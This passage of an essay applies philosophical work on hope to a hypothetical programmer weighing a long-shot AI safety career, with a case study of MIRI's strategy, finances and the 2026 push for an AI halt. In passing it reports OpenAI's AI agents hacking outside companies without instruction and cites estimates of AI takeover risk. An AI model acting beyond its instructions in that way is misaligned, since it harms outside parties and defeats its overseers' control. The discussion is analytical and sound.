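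The author doesn't think the workload alone explains this. The resident already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and in the Bay Area people talked about AI safety at lunch, at home and at parties. A senior programme manager suggested to the author that the moral stakes make it hard to stop working, because someone who thinks her work might help prevent extinction always has another reason to keep going. This is one person's account of an intense summer, and the author says that other high-pressure fields may be much the same.

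The essay also considers people who change careers after about ten years in another field, as the researcher would. They may have a spouse, children, close friends, professional standing and a city they like, so besides believing that AI is dangerous, they need a job that uses their skills and a move that suits the rest of their lives. By that standard, the researcher should find out exactly what she would be doing on the programme, and for whom, before she resigns from the bank. Putting the programme's chance of success at 2% doesn't settle whether she would spend three years there under a manager who never tells her what he wants.

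### What Martin's norm would have to mean

Suppose Ruth joins anyway, the work suits her, and her hope helps her through the dull months. Under Martin's norm, her hope has to promote her ends. Blöser and Stahl consider three things that could promote them (the outcome, the ends of the hopeful activities and the effects of hoping) and object to all three.

If the norm requires the outcome to serve the hoper's ends, Ruth's plans do well, because her hope may move her to work for something that would benefit nearly everything she cares about. Bess does badly because she can't influence the drug. Blöser and Stahl add that a good outcome doesn't obviously make it rational to fantasise, since fantasising doesn't bring anything about. This version of the norm would also give Ruth no reason to avoid a useless programme, since humanity's survival would serve her ends whichever one she joined.

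The norm might apply instead to the ends of the activities. Blöser and Stahl reply that fantasy and anticipation typically aren't done for the sake of an end. Ruth can daydream about a safer world without trying to achieve anything by it. Planning does have an end, and their example is someone who hopes to win the Nobel Prize in chemistry and saves a little money each month to spend on sightseeing when he collects it. Saving may serve him well even if he never wins. That makes it reasonable to save, but it doesn't make it reasonable to treat his wish for the prize as the reason for saving, because the benefit has almost nothing to do with what he hopes for.

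This objection applies to much of Ruth's financial planning. Half a day of ordinary software work each week is sensible because it would help her find a job if the programme closed, but it would be just as sensible if she hoped to become an astronaut. The two tables show that her family could afford the career, but they do not support her hope that the programme will help avert catastrophe.

The third possibility is that the effects of hoping, or the pleasure of it, must serve her ends. Any benefit could then make a hope rational as long as the hope had only minor drawbacks. Blöser and Stahl think this leaves out how the content of the hope relates to the person's other ends, and they give two examples of the problem.

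One is a cancer patient who would feel better if she hoped for a very unlikely recovery but refuses to. She sees such a hope as deluded and self-absorbed, like a child's expectation that things will always go her way. They think she has a reason to refuse even though hoping would benefit her overall. A researcher could feel the same about hoping to help save the world, especially if she suspects she enjoys the role. She might do the work out of duty, without Ruth's daydreams.

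The other example is a political activist whose hope for change brings her no recognisable benefit and promotes none of her ends. Blöser and Stahl think she may still have a reason to hope. This case is harder to judge because hope normally helps activists keep going, and someone trying to imagine a hope with no benefits may still count the usual ones without noticing. The patient's refusal is the stronger example, because the benefits of hoping are plain in her case and she still has an objection to it.

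### Hope as part of who she is

Blöser and Stahl conclude that some hopes are rational because they are part of the hoper's practical identity. A person's practical identity is a set of commitments that makes a certain kind of life seem worth living to her and certain considerations count as reasons for her. They take the idea from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who thinks people get many of their reasons from the norms of roles such as teacher or citizen. A parent, for example, treats her child's needs as reasons to act, and part of being a parent is hoping that the child will be happy.

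Blöser and Stahl call hopes of this kind fundamental. A parent's hope for her child's happiness is part of being a parent, not a means of remaining one. Similarly, an activist who became resigned to failure would stop seeing certain things as reasons to act, and to that extent she would become a different person. If she wants to remain who she is, she has a reason to keep hoping. Blöser and Stahl say that this reason may outweigh a cost-benefit analysis, though they accept that costs and benefits can also affect her decision.

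Luc Bovens relates the value of hope to love. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that hope can be valuable even when it can't help bring anything about, because giving mental energy to another person's well-being is part of loving them. Ruth's hope that her children will grow old is surely valuable in this way, whatever its effects, but she can hope for that just as well while working at the bank.

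Fundamental hope therefore supports much less than the choice of a career. Blöser and Stahl distinguish hopes that are essential to an identity from hopes that merely follow from it. A philosopher who hopes for a particular post in her faculty would still be a philosopher without that hope. It is much harder to imagine a philosopher with no hope of ever having a meaningful philosophical discussion. They also say that a committed activist needn't hope for success in any particular sequence of events, though the ability to develop hope when a suitable movement comes along may be part of who she is.

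On that distinction, the hope that humanity avoids catastrophe might be essential to Ruth's identity as someone who works on AI safety. The hope that *this* programme will help looks more like the philosopher's hope for a post. So even after eight years, fundamental hope would support the outcome she gives a 10% chance, but would give her no special reason to stay with the programme she gives 2%.

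It offers her even less before she joins, because a reason to preserve an identity applies only to people who already have it, and Ruth is a programmer at a bank. Blöser and Stahl set aside the question of when to adopt new hopes. If Ruth could justify joining by pointing to the person she would become, the treasure hunter could have justified his search the same way.

Ruth might appeal to an identity she already has. Blöser and Stahl discuss Charles Taylor's view that some choices can't be settled by counting satisfied desires. Someone deciding whether to start a family in the suburbs or join a religious community in India also has to decide what kind of person to be, and Taylor thinks she can only do this by drawing on values she already holds. Ruth may have thought of herself since childhood as someone who helps when other people are in danger. That could give her a reason to do something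 about AI catastrophe regardless of how doing so affects her mood or income. But she could also live up to that identity in other jobs, by giving money, or by working on a different danger, so she still has to compare this programme with those alternatives before choosing it.

A new identity can also form quickly. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes how most of a summer at Constellation changed whom its author talked to and which career choices seemed reasonable. After three years, Ruth may have a reason to stay that she didn't have when she joined, simply because the job has changed her. To allow for that, before she starts she could write down what the programme would need to achieve by the first review, and ask an old colleague from the bank to go through the list with her. The essay recommends friends and relatives from outside the field for a similar purpose,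 since they may notice changes that newer friends miss.

Martin has a good reply to Blöser and Stahl, and they supply part of it. They point out that Martin says Bess may need her hope to keep her scheme of ends "from falling apart", and they take this as a hint of their own view, which Martin doesn't develop. She could develop it by saying that being an activist is one of the activist's ends. Hoping is then part of achieving that end, as playing the slow movement is part of playing a sonata. The cancer patient who refuses to hope fits the norm too, because being clear-sighted is one of her ends and hoping would damage it. Martin asks that hopeful activities cohere with a person's ends as well as promote them, so her account can explain both cases.

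The reply makes the norm more plausible but also easier to satisfy, because almost anyone could defend a hope by saying that it belongs to the kind of person she wants to be. Blöser and Stahl avoid this by requiring the identity itself to have moral value. A mafioso's hope to make more money by becoming better at blackmail may be central to who he is, but on their view it gains no value from that. Martin would need a similar restriction on what counts as a *rational* scheme of ends, or the mafioso's hope would satisfy the norm.

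Ruth meets that restriction, since protecting other people from catastrophe is a good thing to care about. The difficulty is that she can care about it without taking the job, or after leaving it. If the programme is making no progress after six years, she could return to the bank, give away part of her salary, read the field's new papers on the train, and keep hoping that somebody succeeds.

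## Organising an institution around an unlikely success

If Ruth goes back to the bank after six years, the programme still has an office lease, a funder and a dozen employees, some of whom moved their families to join it. Ruth only had to decide what a 2% chance was worth to her, but the programme's director has to decide how much of a donor's money and how many years of his employees' lives the same chance justifies. Most of these people know less than he does about how the work is going.

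### Whether an organisation can hope

People say that a charity hopes to eradicate a disease or that an airline hopes to avoid a strike. Martin's analysis is about individuals, but an organisation can have something like each of its four elements.

An institution's mission can play the part of desire if it affects what the institution does. Many companies have mission statements that nobody consults. But if the directors turn down a well-paid contract because it wouldn't help avert catastrophe, the mission affects their decisions much as a desire affects a person's. They are also treating the mission as a reason for what they do, which is Martin's fourth element.

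An organisation's stated estimates can serve as its credence, although its members may disagree about them. In autumn 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Their median answer was nine years and their mean was 14.6, raised partly by one answer of 52. If a donor had asked how long MIRI expected to have, it could have defended either "nine years" or "nearly fifteen". An organisation needs a rule for combining its members' credences, and its leaders should preferably choose that rule before they know which answer will impress donors.

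An institution's spending rules can do the job of the licensing stance. A foundation might let any employee spend £20,000 on an idea with a 2% chance of working, require a board vote to spend £2 million, and forbid anyone to borrow against a grant that will arrive only if the idea succeeds. These rules don't change the 2% estimate. They are also easier to adopt than the stance Martin describes. Han-Pile doubted that people could take that stance for practical reasons, but a board can pass a rule whether or not its members feel hopeful.

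An organisation has no feelings or imaginings of its own, though its employees may look forward to success and picture it in detail. Martin treats hope as a syndrome whose parts need not all be present, so one could either say that organisations hope in a reduced sense or reserve the word for people. The choice matters little here, because an organisation can certainly make plans based on a slim chance of success, and those plans use up money and careers.

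### Why Bess's defence does not carry over

Bess can defend her hope by saying that she needs it to hold herself together. The director might similarly say that the programme would collapse if his staff stopped hoping.

It matters for Bess's own sake that she holds together, whereas the programme matters only for what it does for the world and for the people in it. If it closes, a dozen people lose their jobs, which is a real harm, but they can look for other work and the donor can give the money to someone else. "We need this hope to survive as an organisation" is therefore a poor answer to a donor asking whether the organisation should survive.

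Bess's hope also takes up mostly her own time, and she can judge whether it fits her own scheme of ends. The director's staff have a dozen different schemes of ends between them. A hope that keeps him cheerful could be bad for a junior researcher who has put off having children because of it. He also may not demand that she share it, since a slim chance can permit hope but not require it, and she can do her job well without it.

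He could make the better argument that hope might change the odds of some collective outcomes. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, appeared on an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking about whether resignation is part of the danger from AI, and whether a credible movement for coordination could make a better future more likely. Suppose ten countries would each sign an agreement if they expected the other nine to sign. If all ten are resigned to failure, none signs, and their pessimism proves correct. An organisation that persuaded them agreement was possible might help bring it about, whereas Bess's hope has no effect on the drug.

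This is a reason to encourage hope only if there is evidence that the encouragement works, and it does not justify exaggeration. If campaigners tell each government that the other nine have nearly agreed, the first government to check with a neighbour will stop believing them.

### How MIRI has acted on a low chance

MIRI is a useful case because its leaders have said for years that their plans will probably fail. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he realised that such AI would not automatically share human values, and most of the research turned to alignment. At that time, MIRI hoped somebody would solve the technical problem in time.

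In 2017 MIRI added a new set of engineering-heavy research projects. Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote in December 2020 that this push had largely failed, in the sense that "neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope in it" to keep their main efforts there. Martin calls this kind of judgement a licensing stance. Soares thought the chance of success was too small to justify the institute's main effort, though he didn't say it had fallen to zero. It was still enough for MIRI to keep supporting the projects on a reduced scale while its leaders looked for better plans. MIRI's history describes this period, in which Yudkowsky also published "Death with Dignity", as "chasing what scraps of hope remained."

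The next change began in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and MIRI announced it formally in 2024. Bourgon explained that MIRI's leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful about politics, because the public and officials had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than the leaders expected. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said its new objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. If governments wouldn't go that far, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop development later.

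MIRI's leaders thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan they knew of was even less likely to. They therefore built up a communications team and a group to work on technical governance, which includes questions such as how inspectors could tell what a data centre is being used for. Technical alignment research was no longer MIRI's main priority, though it kept a small amount of it.

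Backing the best available plan is a sensible way to choose between plans once someone has decided to spend the money. But that rule can't show that the money should be spent, because following it would mean backing a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance if every other plan were worse. Like the researcher, MIRI's leaders have to ask what the same money and years could do elsewhere.

Some people doubted that MIRI had chosen its best plan. One staff member disagreed with the new strategy, arguing that research was what the institute did best and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. An outside critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical work. If the critic is right, the new strategy harms other people's projects even when it fails.

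After MIRI (2024) published its June newsletter, a reader asked why MIRI wouldn't want to sponsor the research that a pause is supposed to make time for. Someone replied that it still sponsored some. A fuller answer would be that MIRI could work for the pause while other people did the research. But much still has to go right after a halt begins. Soares and Yudkowsky think that humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence and should first find ways to make people smarter. A five-year treaty would probably be of little use to them, because they need one that lasts until those smarter people exist and have solved alignment.

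At the end of 2024, MIRI had just over two years of reserves and decided not to hold a fundraiser (MIRI 2024). In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and the governance team drafted an international agreement to go with it. They hoped that officials and voters who understood the danger would press for a halt. MIRI spent about $7.1 million that year, and its leaders said the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned. They also said members of Congress had told them the book influenced their thinking, though they admitted it was too early to assess its effect.

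That December MIRI (2025) asked donors for $6 million, in its first fundraiser for six years. It raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from a grant-making fund. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. Before these gifts, it had expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, partly on new staff, and to shift effort from writing new material to helping other people use what it had already written.

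During the fundraiser, a critic asked MIRI for a list of its past projects, with their costs and results, and for a reason to donate, which other organisations could give. An employee, speaking only for himself, answered that MIRI tries many unusual things that each have a small chance of working, and that it doesn't justify each one exhaustively. He said that donors who want measurable results should send more of their money elsewhere, and that the failed research push was the right bet at the time. He added that people at MIRI seem fairly well calibrated when they estimate a project's chance of success, meaning that about one in ten of the projects they put at 10% should succeed.

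He was frank about the risk that donors were taking, but they couldn't check whether the estimated chances of success were well calibrated. If people at MIRI write down such percentages, they could publish them for all the projects that aren't dangerous to describe, and add the results later. Readers should expect a run of failures among projects given a 5% chance of success. Without the list, a donor can't distinguish an organisation that makes good long-shot bets from one that makes bad ones, because both fail most of the time.

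There is also a dispute about whether MIRI's estimates follow the evidence. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that its authors had reached the same conclusions as in 2008, when AI systems worked quite differently. The same employee replied that the argument never depended on the type of system, only on how capable it is and how precisely anyone can set its goals. That could well be true, but MIRI's leaders should then be able to say what would lower their estimate of the danger, since a change in the underlying technology didn't. They have been much readier to change their minds about strategy. When Bourgon announced the move into policy, he said MIRI should drop any old belief or approach that turned out to be wrong. Ruth would find that harder after ten years in the field, because the work would have become part of who she was.

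By 2026 MIRI stated on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response was to stop all AI development until somebody solves alignment. In the autumn its staff were running a news service called AI StopWatch and updating a memo of Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation. MIRI has also offered 1,000 free copies of the book to celebrate "still being alive and fighting".

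### How likely a halt looked by the end of 2026

MIRI now hopes for an internationally agreed halt, and events in 2026 gave supporters of a halt some reason to think it more likely. In July more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents hacked outside companies without anyone telling them to. Afterwards over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column that opposes a complete stop. In the letter, as quoted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of several of the companies.

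In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress, and the heads of several rival companies endorsed the idea within days. President Trump then brought AI developers to the White House, where they agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. That month, Senator Sanders also proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), and most respondents in a poll cited by Townhall wanted an immediate halt to its development.

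Most of this concerned a different outcome from the halt that MIRI's plan seeks. The employees asked for the means to slow down, which people could build and never use. Amodei asked for slower progress, which a company can agree to while still intending to build superintelligence. If slower development reassures the public, it could even reduce demand for a halt.

The strongest evidence against a halt is the opposition of Trump, whose agreement it would most need. When he met Xi Jinping in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was firmer at a summit in Shenzhen in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology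 and calling it "almost completely good". An international halt without the United States would leave out most of the leading companies, so his refusal outweighs a thousand signatures unless he changes his mind or leaves office.

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they would hold regular discussions, with plans that include sharing methods of testing advanced models and warning each other of serious incidents. In November, according to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI, but they didn't put this in any written statement. A direct line for reporting accidents would be useful if the two countries ever wanted to negotiate a halt quickly, though it doesn't commit either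 of them to stop anything.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, think a treaty is a "non-starter" as things stand. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, Jeremie Harris pointed out that the Senate would have to ratify it and that nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped. The brothers expect Trump and Xi to negotiate only after an AI accident that kills people, perhaps a month-long power cut. If they are right, the most useful thing MIRI can do may be to have a workable agreement ready for that day, grim as it is for hope to depend on a disaster. Its governance team's work on the off switch would then be worth more than another year of trying to persuade Trump.

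The companies later went further than the governments. On 30 November Anthropic said that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes both measures, along with an essay in which OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Anthropic gives something up by taking these measures, which makes them better evidence than a signature. But they are small, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research inside the company continues. Amodei said that only a law could make every company comply.

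Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, also wants to slow AI development now. In a series of lectures that November, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast as they could. He shares much of MIRI's fear but not its plan, and he argued in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that shutting down all AI development is harder than it sounds.

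Suppose a donor began the year with a 2% credence that governments would agree on a halt in time, or odds of 1 to 49. She judges that the year's calls for restraint were three times as likely in a world heading for a halt as in one that wasn't, so her odds rise to 3 to 49, or about 5.8%. She then judges that Trump's refusal was only half as likely in a world heading for a halt, so her odds fall to 1.5 to 49, or about 3%. The figures are invented, and another donor could defend different ones, but they show how a donor's credence can reasonably stay low after a dramatic year.

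She would be wrong to treat the letter, Amodei's essay, the other executives' endorsements and the White House agreement as four independent pieces of evidence. If she tripled her odds for each, they would rise to 81 to 49, and she would think a halt more likely than not. But all four came after the same hacking incident, and several were responses to one another, so the other three added much less evidence than the first.

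The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published shortly before the September summit, adds in its full title that readers shouldn't count them out either. MIRI can reasonably take the same attitude towards a halt. Its staff can plan for one by drafting the agreement and working out how to verify it, but it would be reckless of them to advise anyone to stop preparing for a world without a halt.

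### The portfolio argument

A funder who hears that MIRI will probably fail may reply that she doesn't need it to succeed. She backs many projects, and she expects most of them to come to nothing. If she funds twenty that each have a 3% chance, and the result of each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.03)^{20}=1-0.97^{20}\approx 0.456$$

or about 46%. That looks like a sensible thing to spend money on, even though each project on its own looks hopeless.

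This argument depends heavily on the projects being independent. Suppose instead that all twenty are campaigns that will succeed if the US president changes his mind and fail otherwise. The chance of at least one success is then 3%, the same as if she had funded only one. Most real portfolios probably fall between these two cases. In the table below, every project needs some shared condition to hold, such as governments being willing to act, and the projects are independent of one another once it does.

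| Chance that the shared condition holds | Each project's chance if it holds | Each project's overall chance | Chance of at least one success in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (fully independent) | 3% | 3% | 45.6% |
| 50% | 6% | 3% | 35.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 3% | 10.0% |
| 3% (fully correlated) | 100% | 3% | 3% |

A project manager would report the same 3% in every row, so the funder can't tell which row she is in by asking each project for its odds. She has to ask what would make all the projects fail together.

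The row also affects what she should fund next. With full independence, the twentieth project raises the chance of at least one success from 43.9% to 45.6%, a gain of 1.7 percentage points. If all twenty depend on a condition with a 10% chance, the twentieth adds only about 0.003 percentage points, because the other nineteen were already almost certain to produce a success if the condition held. She would do far better to spend the money on making the condition more likely, since raising its chance from 10% to 11% adds about one percentage point.

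MIRI's book, its briefings for officials and its draft agreements all depend on governments being willing to act, so twenty more projects of that kind would add little protection. In its favour, MIRI is trying to create that willingness, which many other people's plans also depend on. For example, an alignment researcher whose method needs another five years would benefit from a halt that provided them. A funder could reasonably support both MIRI and research that might work even if no government acts, and hope that the two don't fail for the same reason.

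She should also be clear about what counts as a success. The 46% is the chance that at least one project achieves its own aim. It is the chance of averting catastrophe only if achieving any one of those aims would be enough, and a treaty that one side secretly breaks would not avert catastrophe.

Suppose each of the twenty projects employs five people for ten years. In every row of the table, an average of 97 of those hundred people will have worked on a project that failed. Spreading the money makes the funder's position safer, but it does not reduce that number, and each employee still has one project and one career. If one project succeeds, the funder has achieved her goal, while 95 people have spent ten years on the other nineteen.

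Those people may not mind much, since they wanted the catastrophe averted and somebody averted it. They benefit from the portfolio as much as the funder does, but they don't lose equally when it fails. Moskovitz's $10 million presumably won't affect how he lives in old age, whereas a researcher who leaves a bank at 34 and returns at 44 may never recover the lost income. Failure can also hurt people who never joined. If a badly run campaign convinces politicians that worries about AI are silly, everyone else in the field has to deal with those politicians afterwards.

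### What an institution owes the people whose hope it recruits

Martin considered the ethics of recruiting hopeful people before she wrote *How We Hope*. In *Hope and Exploitation* (2008), a paper on medical research, she asks how doctors can encourage patients to hope without taking unfair advantage of them. She argues that a researcher or drug company can exploit a patient's hope by much subtler means than lying about the drug. Hope affects how people deliberate, and it can make their deliberation better or worse by their own standards.

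Imagine a recruiter who accurately tells Bess that her chance of benefit is below 1%. He then spends forty minutes on the one patient who recovered, shows her photographs of the man with his grandchildren, and mentions that the last place in the trial may be gone by morning. Bess knows the odds, but by the end of the meeting she hasn't asked about the side effects or thought about where she wants to spend her last months, both of which she had meant to do. The recruiter has deliberately used her hope to distract her from questions she considers important.

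The director could do the same to Ruth without saying anything false. He might put "2%" on his third slide, spend the rest of the evening talking about the world they could save together, and make her an offer that expires on Friday. He may believe every word and badly want her to join, which would make it harder for him to notice what he was doing. They both want the programme to succeed, but he also has a post to fill, and she has two children and nine months of savings.

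At the least, he owes Ruth the odds of the relevant outcome. A portfolio's 46% chance of success is a good reason for a funder to pay for twenty projects, but quoting it in a job interview would mislead her. She needs the programme's own 2% chance, an honest range around it, and some idea of how much difference she would make. He should also tell her how his earlier predictions turned out, including the bad ones.

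MIRI has been more candid than most organisations. Its leaders have publicly called their own plans very unlikely to work, and its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. But "very unlikely" could mean 10% or one in a thousand, and the difference matters to someone deciding whether to move to California. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI told donors that the default outcome was lethal and that the situation was not hopeless, but gave no probability of a halt. A rough range would be more useful, even if the leaders said they weren't confident in it.

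The appeal also had a deadline, and donors gave $582,427 on 31 December alone, about a third of what individuals contributed over the whole fundraiser. The deadline was real, because the $1.6 million in matching money depended on what donors gave before it passed. Deadlines can hurry people past their doubts, so it would have been exploitative for MIRI to invent one. People deciding whether to give ten years deserve much longer than people deciding whether to give $100, and an institution could insist that they take a month and talk to somebody who thinks the plan is a bad one.

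MIRI's experience is some evidence that candour about poor odds needn't drive people away to rivals who promise more. Two years after its leaders called their policy work very unlikely to succeed, MIRI had completed the largest fundraiser in its history and received another $12.9 million. This is only one case, and two donors supplied most of the money. Candour may also attract more suitable applicants, because someone who joins after hearing that the chance of success is 2% is less likely to feel cheated in the seventh year than someone who was told "we can do this".

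An institution that states the odds is still responsible for what happens when the likely outcome occurs. Ruth would have been about £13,300 short if the programme had closed after ten years. The director could cover that by setting aside £1,330 a year for her, or about £16,000 a year for twelve people in her position. He could also let each of them spend half a day a week keeping up skills that another employer would pay for. He has told his funder that the programme will probably fail, so his budget should include the cost of failure.

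## Telling when hope has gone wrong and when to give it up

Money set aside for failure only helps if somebody decides that the programme has failed. Ruth might conclude in her fifth year that the programme no longer deserves her time, and still wake up excited about the next result. Her hope would then be recalcitrant, because it would have outlasted her judgement that it was justified.

### Hoping against one's own judgement

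Milona and Stockdale use hopes of this kind to argue against Martin. In one case, taken from Bovens, a man at a car race catches himself daydreaming about a spectacular crash and feels drawn to the part of the track where one is most likely. He hopes for a crash and is deeply ashamed of this hope. In another case, a person strongly hopes to get back together with an abusive former partner while believing that this would be terrible.

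On Martin's analysis, a hopeful person treats her desire as a reason for hopeful activities and is ready to justify them. The spectator does neither, yet he seems to hope. Milona and Stockdale compare the analysis with theories on which fear includes a judgement that something is dangerous. Many people are afraid on planes even though they judge flying to be safe, and it is hard to believe that they all hold contradictory beliefs. Most philosophers of emotion have rejected such theories for this reason.

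Many of those philosophers now compare emotions to perceptions. A stick half in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and Milona and Stockdale think hope works similarly. They keep the standard account's desire and belief, and add that the hopeful person sees the possibility as encouraging, meaning it seems to give her reasons to pursue the outcome. To Bess, the prospect of more time with her grandchildren looks like a reason to seek the cure. The spectator sees the crash in a similar way but doesn't endorse how it looks to him.

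Milona and Stockdale conclude that hope is about reasons, whereas an older view holds that it presents its object as good. They argue that if Bess's chance of a cure fell to one in a trillion, a strong hope would be out of proportion. The cure would be just as good, but she would have less reason to pursue it. A hope can therefore be for the right thing and still be too strong, as in their other example, an intense hope that all social oppression will end within one's lifetime.

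Stonestreet reaches a similar problem by imagining that Alan says, "I can't help hoping that this drug will provide a cure after all." On Martin's analysis, the desire is the only part of hope that he can't help. Stonestreet wonders whether he is only expressing the strength of his desire, but then it is odd that he says "hoping" rather than "wishing". She also suggests that he is showing weakness of will. That explanation would fit if Alan put off writing his will, because on the Kantian view he would have to accept his desire as a reason in order to act on it, even if he disowned the reason afterwards. It fits less well if a daydream comes over him while he is washing up.

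Martin can reply that these are not hopes in the fullest sense. Milona and Stockdale point out that nobody defends the judgement theory of fear by saying that the nervous passenger isn't afraid in the fullest sense. The comparison is good because the spectator has the desire, the fantasies and the pull towards a particular seat, and lacks only his own approval. Martin's analysis still suits someone who is deliberating, but it leaves out the hopes that people most need help with.

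Whichever theory is right, Ruth can feel hopeful without having judged that a 2% chance is enough. If hope resembles perception, her feeling might be some evidence that she has reasons to stay, just as the look of the stick is some evidence of its shape. But a friendly seminar or a good night's sleep can make her more hopeful without affecting the odds, so she needs to check the judgement separately. She could write down the chance, what she plans to do because of it and what she would have to give up, leaving out how she feels, and then ask whether she would advise a friend to follow the same plan.

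### Grounds for giving up a hope

A person should give up a hope when its outcome becomes impossible. If someone proved that the programme's method could never work, Ruth would have nothing left to hope for from it. But research seldom ends with such a proof. Her chance is more likely to slip from 2% to 1% and then to 0.3%, with success still possible throughout. If she waits until success is impossible, she may never leave.

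It is hard to say what failure would look like for some hopes. The Crow, a Native American people, lost much of what gave their lives meaning when they had to move to a reservation. Their chief, Plenty Coups, kept what the philosopher Jonathan Lear calls radical hope. Blöser and Stahl explain that this is hope for a good that people don't yet have the concepts to understand. According to Stonestreet, Martin thinks experience can't decisively count against such a hope, because nobody can picture what would fulfil it. A researcher's hope that humanity will survive by some route nobody has thought of is rather similar. She can keep it for as long as she likes, but it gives her no reason to stay in a particular programme, because she could keep it whatever happened there.

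A person also has reason to give up a hope when the activities involved in it stop serving her ends. Blöser and Stahl accept this for hopes that are rational mainly because of their benefits. But fundamental hopes can be worth keeping even when their harms outweigh their benefits, so Blöser and Stahl look for other grounds for giving them up.

Someone who hopes for an outcome may lower her estimate of its probability, or keep the estimate and decide that it is no longer high enough. Blöser and Stahl describe a young activist who works for sweeping political change that she knows is unlikely. Later in life, she thinks only more probable outcomes, such as small improvements, justify her efforts. Whether her change of mind is reasonable depends on whether she has reason to remain the person she was.

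Her identity may also stop supporting the hope, which can happen in several ways:

- She no longer thinks the identity requires it. A mother may decide that she can love her children without fantasising about their success.
- She no longer thinks the identity is worth keeping. In an example from Charles Taylor, a member of a racial minority feels ashamed of not fitting in, then comes to see her unease as an awareness of subtle discrimination. Her old hope of being accepted may now look submissive, and she may hope to find a community of her own.
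- The identity is no longer available. Nobody today can be a nineteenth-century nobleman, because the society that made such a life possible has gone for good.

Ruth could lose an identity in this last way even if her method were sound. Suppose she thinks of herself as an independent researcher whose findings AI companies adopt, but the companies stop reading outside research. She would then have reason to give up the hopes that go with that role, no matter how attached to it she was.

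Ruth will find it harder to notice that her activities have stopped serving her ends. After six years, she may, like the treasure hunter, have some ends only because of the work, so the job will seem to fit her scheme of ends even if the method stopped improving long ago. Leaving may also look like a moral failure. Blöser and Stahl, following Taylor, say that people with deep commitments would regard losing them as a loss of sensitivity to what matters. Ruth may therefore think that colleagues who left have stopped caring, and fear becoming like them, but none of this is evidence about whether the method works. She can better test the job by whether it serves her family's security and humanity's survival, since she would care about both even if she left.

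### Carrying on after setbacks

Ruth can't reconsider whether to leave after every bad week, or she would never finish anything difficult. Often she doesn't need to, because most setbacks are weak evidence. Suppose that a certain kind of experiment fails in 90% of programmes that go on to succeed and 98% of those that don't. If it fails in hers, she should multiply her odds of 1 to 49 by 0.90/0.98, which lowers her credence from 2% to about 1.8%. But ten independent setbacks of the same strength would lower it from 2% to below 0.9%, even though none of them alone would be a good reason to leave. She should therefore write each one down and consider them all together on a date she has already chosen.

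In *Grit*, Morton and Paul argue that people often quit because they lose confidence that further effort will succeed. Perseverance therefore depends partly on "epistemic resilience", which Rioux (2021) describes in *Hope as a Source of Grit* as a disposition to demand especially strong evidence before abandoning an initially positive view of one's chances. Morton and Paul think this disposition can be rational to some extent, though that depends partly on whether the person faces severe poverty or oppression. Epistemic resilience is of limited use to Ruth, who never had a positive view of her chances.

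Rioux thinks hope can keep people going without that confidence. She imagines two novelists, Gabriel and Jules, who have spent two years on their first books and been rejected by the same six publishers. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely. Jules looks for other work, while Gabriel revises his manuscript and sends it out again. According to Rioux, Gabriel pays more attention to how good success would be than to how unlikely it is, so he cares more about choosing something that might go very well than something that will probably go fairly well.

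She makes this precise with Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows people to differ in how much weight they give to unlikely good outcomes. If an option has two possible results, its value is

$$u_{\text{low}}+r(p)\,(u_{\text{high}}-u_{\text{low}})$$

where *u* is how much the person values each result, *p* is the chance of the better one, and *r* expresses his attitude to risk. Standard expected utility sets *r*(*p*) equal to *p*. Suppose that publication is worth 100 to both men, failure is worth 0, and giving up for an ordinary job is worth 20. At a 10% chance of publication, carrying on is worth only 10 to Jules, who follows the standard rule. If Gabriel's *r*(*p*) is the square root of *p*, it is worth about 32 to him. Both men choose rationally by this theory, without disagreeing about the odds.

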